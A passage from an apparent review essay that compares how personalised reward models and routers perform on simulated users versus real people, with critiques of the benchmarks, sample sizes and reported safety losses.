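LoRe came first in every test, so a developer who had relied on PersonalLLM would have picked the right method. But they might well have discarded PAL, which came last of the four trained methods on PersonalLLM but second on both sets of real choices. The gaps between PAL, VPL and the shared model on PersonalLLM are about the size of the variation between repeated runs, so there was little reason in the simulated results to prefer any of the three.

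The PersonalLLM results also gave no sign that PAL and VPL could do worse than the shared model on new users. At α = 0.001, PAL and VPL both predicted 86.5% of new users' choices, about the same as the shared model's 86.4%. For new users on PRISM, PAL scored 59.0% and VPL 58.2%, below the shared model's 61.0%. PAL's good average on PRISM came from people it had seen in training, for whom it scored 70.8%.

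LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM for both new and existing participants. Its ten-point lead over the shared model is surprisingly large, given that it was fitted to only about four choices from each new person. Bose and colleagues also say that these participants averaged seven dialogues each, which would make about 9,000, but PRISM contains only 8,011 conversations. They may have counted single turns. If so, a person's training and test choices could come from the same conversation, which would make prediction easier. A researcher could test how much of the lead comes from personalization by shuffling the fitted weights among participants and measuring how far accuracy falls.

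### Why 94% and 71% can't be compared

The PersonalLLM scores are higher partly because the test is easier. Each pair consists of a user's favourite and least favourite of eight responses. If the user's true scores for the eight responses followed a normal distribution, and a reward model estimated each score with an error as large as the spread of the scores, the model would choose correctly between two random responses 75% of the time. It would be right about 96% of the time on the best and worst of eight, because their scores are on average two and a half times as far apart.

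People also contradict themselves, so a perfect method could reach 100% on PersonalLLM but not on PRISM. LoRe's lead over the shared model is therefore more informative than its score, but the comparison between datasets depends on how the lead is measured. In percentage points, the lead was about the same on PersonalLLM (7.4) as on PRISM (8.5). However, LoRe removed 54% of the shared model's errors on PersonalLLM at α = 0.001, 23% on PRISM and 8% to 14% on Reddit.

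PersonalLLM also favours LoRe because both represent a user's preferences as a weighted sum. One version of PAL assumes that each user likes responses close to an ideal point, which isn't how PersonalLLM's users work. This could explain why PAL did comparatively better with real people. LoRe's wins on PRISM and Reddit show that its success doesn't depend entirely on sharing PersonalLLM's assumption. Still, comparisons on simulated users should include some users, such as persona judges, whose preferences follow a rule that none of the methods assumes.

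### How much personalisation seems to help

Dong and colleagues ran a wider comparison on eight of PersonalLLM's reward models, the simulated users in P-SOUPS, and five Reddit raters. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly when given the most training data.

| Method | PersonalLLM | P-SOUPS | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 74 | 49 | 64 |
| Shared model told the user's ID | 72 | 50 | 61 |
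| Separate reward model for each user | 86 | 80 | 62 |
| VPL | 74 | 62 | 64 |
| GPO | 81 | 51 | 59 |
| Personalised reward model | 88 | 86 | 68 |
| Language model shown three similar past choices | 51 | 48 | 49 |

GPO trains a small extra network on many users so that it can predict a new user's preferences from a few examples. The personalised reward model learns both a set of numbers for each user and what all users share. It performed best on all three datasets, and the prompted language model, which had only 7 billion parameters, performed worst.

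PersonalLLM's simulated users were a poor guide to how the middle five of the seven methods ranked on Reddit. Kendall's tau between the two rankings of all seven is 0.48, but nearly all of that agreement comes from the methods in first and last place. Among the other five, four pairs keep their order, five reverse it and one is tied in both.

Training a separate reward model for each user raised accuracy by 12 points for the simulated users in PersonalLLM and 31 for those in P-SOUPS, but lowered it by 2 for real users on Reddit. With only 1,000 training samples, the personalised reward model was 6 points more accurate than the shared one on PersonalLLM but 2 points less accurate on Reddit. A developer relying on PersonalLLM might therefore start personalising before having enough data for it to help real users.

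Dong and colleagues explain these differences by how much room a dataset leaves for personalisation, which is the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the best accuracy that users' own consistency allows. Developers can estimate this gap for their own users before building anything. Suppose people make the same choice 75% of the time when asked twice. If every choice is equally noisy, they pick the answer they really prefer about 85% of the time, so no method can predict more than about 85% of their choices. A shared model that scores 64% would then leave at most about 21 points to gain.

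A single user can also account for much of a simulated gain. Across the PersonalLLM users in Dong and colleagues' results, separate reward models beat the shared model by an average of 8.6 points. More than half of that gain came from one user, who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. Accuracy for this user rose from 35% to 71%. Without this user, the average gain would be 4.7 points. If this user is the cost model with the wrong sign, much of the gain came from learning that sign error.

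Conclusions about GPO can depend heavily on the set-up, even within PersonalLLM. Dong and colleagues found that it adapted to new users very quickly. After 30 choices it predicted 83% of a new user's preferences, close to the 85% of a reward model trained on that user's full data. But when Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 100 mixtures in the PAFO study, it scored 80.6%, below the 83.2% of a shared reward model. For the 15 users with the rarest preferences, it scored 34.0% against the shared model's 56.7%. GPO was also five points worse than the shared model on the Reddit raters.

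PAFO is meant to help users with rare preferences. It first trains specialist reward models for the majority and the minority, then trains one model to imitate whichever specialist suits each user. This raised accuracy to 75.0% for the 15 minority users and 91.1% for the majority, the best results in the study. The study's other dataset, DSP, also assigned each user one of five preference types, so neither test shows whether PAFO would help real users with rare preferences.

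### Losses in safety and reasoning

Training on simulated preferences can also damage a reward model. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that was good at recognising safe responses and sound reasoning, then trained it further on each dataset. The table shows its percentage accuracy on RewardBench before and after this training.

| Further training on | Safety, shared model | Safety, separate models | Reasoning, shared model | Reasoning, separate models |
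|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 | 92 | 84 | 84 |
| PersonalLLM | 83 | 88 | 75 | 83 |
| P-SOUPS | 70 | 82 | 58 | 77 |
| Reddit | 87 | 93 | 83 | 84 |

The training data seem to have caused more of these losses than personalisation did, although Dong and colleagues call them a "personalization tax". The shared model, which isn't personalised, lost more than the separate models on every dataset. On PersonalLLM, its safety accuracy fell by nine points, compared with four for the separate models. The losses were largest on P-SOUPS, perhaps because training the shared model on its users' opposite preferences overwrote some of what it had learned before.

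Separate models trained on the Reddit raters' choices did not get worse in either category. The losses on PersonalLLM may therefore come from its simulated users, or from differences in the prompts and responses. A reward model that is worse at recognising unsafe responses could also make a chatbot less safe, but Dong and colleagues tested only reward models.

### Training on invented people

Singh and colleagues' FSPO is the most direct test of whether training on persona judges' preferences helps people. A small chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, reads several of a user's earlier choices and then a new question with two possible answers. Training raises the probability of the answer that the simulated user preferred. If A is the preferred answer and B the other, the chatbot's lead for A is

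h = ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))

where π is the probability the chatbot gives to an answer during training, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made beforehand. The penalty is the squared distance between h and a fixed target, so training increases the lead only up to a point. The chatbot practises on many simulated users, and so learns how to use anyone's earlier choices.

Singh and colleagues expected training on simulated users to carry over to real ones by analogy with robotics. Engineers often train a robot in many simulations that vary at random, for example in lighting or friction. None of them matches the real world exactly, but a robot that can handle all of them may handle the real world as one more variation. Similarly, a chatbot trained on enough different invented users might adapt to a real one. The researchers therefore generated answers from varied points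 of view and repaired profiles that gave inconsistent verdicts. They also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, so that the chatbot could apply what it learned from one user to another.

Singh and colleagues tested FSPO with people recruited online. Each participant chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and the FSPO chatbot used these choices to personalise its answers to 11 more. The participant then compared each personalised answer with one from another chatbot. In the first reported results, 25 people preferred FSPO to the original Llama model 71% of the time. In a later version with 50 people, the figure was 68%. Participants also preferred FSPO in 72% of comparisons with a chatbot trained to imitate the varied answers in the dataset.

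The researchers controlled the comparison by matching the length of the answers, removing formatting such as bullet points, and making sure both answers covered the same number of viewpoints. If the 68% comes from 550 independent judgments, its margin of error is about four points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers chose all the questions, which were mostly requests for recommendations and advice, so the result may not hold for questions people would choose to ask.

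FSPO did better with simulated users than with real ones. When GPT-4o judged on behalf of 1,500 simulated users, FSPO beat the original Llama model 82.6% of the time. That is 33 points above an even split, compared with 18 points above with real people, so a little more than half of the lead carried over.

It is less clear how much of the lead came from personalisation. Singh and colleagues also trained a chatbot on the same preferences without telling it who had made each choice. This chatbot gave everyone the same kind of answer, but it still beat the original model 72.4% of the time in simulation. Training on the dataset therefore made answers better for simulated users in general, perhaps because larger models had written many of the examples. That improvement alone could account for a 68% win rate with people. The human study didn't include this chatbot or show participants answers personalised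 for someone else. Either comparison would show whether people liked the personalisation or just the better answers.

Singh and colleagues also applied FSPO to PRISM, where it predicted 82.8% of new participants' choices, against 61.7% for the version without information about the user. This suggests the method can learn from real choices, but it doesn't test whether training on invented users helps, because FSPO seems to have been trained on PRISM itself. The 82.8% is also surprisingly high. When PRISM participants rated and ranked the same four chatbots in PRISM-X, their ratings and rankings agreed on only about 78% of pairs, though those chatbots were probably more alike than the ones in PRISM.

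### Two kinds of simulated user and forty people

Dai and colleagues tested their PersonalizedRouter, which learns which of ten chatbots should answer each user's questions, against four other routers on both simulated and real users. Some simulated users were defined by weights on performance and cost, not on reward models, so they resemble a reward-model mixture only in form. The others were persona judges. The researchers then recruited 40 people, gave them 80 questions with ten answers each, and asked them to pick the answer they liked best. The table shows where each router finished.

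| Router | Weights, 9 users | Weights, 1,000 users | Personas, 9 users | Personas, 1,200 users | 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalizedRouter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RouterDC | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GraphRouter | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| FrugalGPT | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| HybridLLM | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

PersonalizedRouter ranked first in every test. With nine users, the personas ranked the routers in exactly the same order as real users did, while the reward-model mixtures ranked RouterDC too low. In the larger tests, the mixtures matched the real users' order exactly, but the personas didn't, because HybridLLM rose from last place to second in their ranking. HybridLLM chooses between only two chatbots, so it may have done well because the persona judges often favoured one of them. With only five routers and such unstable results, we can't tell from Dai and colleagues' data which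 kind of simulated user better predicts real users' rankings.

The winner's lead with people was also small: it picked a person's favourite answer 43.8% of the time, against 41.3% for RouterDC. If everyone answered all 80 questions and the researchers held back a fifth of the choices for testing, as they did in the simulations, these figures are based on 640 choices, and a gap of 2.5 points could easily be chance. The study also compares how well routers do on each kind of user, but it doesn't show whether a router trained on simulated users would choose well for people, which a company with no user data would need to know.

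### From predicting choices to better answers

Most of these studies measure how well a method predicts choices between existing answers. But a reward model that predicts choices well may not produce a chatbot that gives better answers, which is what a developer wants. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prediction leads to better answers, using 2,830 questions from a dataset that lists what each asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and another that avoided them. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher.

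Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by their accuracy on this benchmark, then used each one to improve a small chatbot. In one test, the chatbot wrote 16 answers to each question and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. In another, they trained the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scored highly. A larger language model then judged the answers against the asker's criteria.

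The ranking from Ma and colleagues' benchmark correlated at 0.26 with the results when the reward model picked answers and at 0.37 when it trained the chatbot. Two benchmarks that Ryan and colleagues built from the choices of PRISM participants and Chatbot Arena users had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark reliably predicts later performance.

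The evidence is weak. With only six reward models, two unrelated rankings would reach a correlation of 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues point out that they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs, which makes the accuracies precise but doesn't add models to the ranking. Their benchmark also had an advantage over the PRISM and Arena benchmarks, because the criteria that determined its right answers also determined how the judge scored the chatbot. Those criteria played no part in making PRISM and Arena.

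By default, the reward models were given no information about the user. The best one tested on the benchmark still scored about 76% on its strongest topic, probably because many of the criteria describe things that most people want. When Ma and colleagues added the user's earlier questions to the prompt, accuracy generally fell. It recovered when another model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria. These results support the doubt about PersonalLLM's comparison with written personas, because that comparison relied on a reward model to make use of one-line profiles.

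The people who asked the questions never judged the chatbot's answers. Annotators confirmed that the benchmark's preferred answers met the listed criteria, and the judge agreed with their ratings on 97.5% of pairs. But an answer can meet every criterion and still disappoint the person who asked, for instance by being too long.
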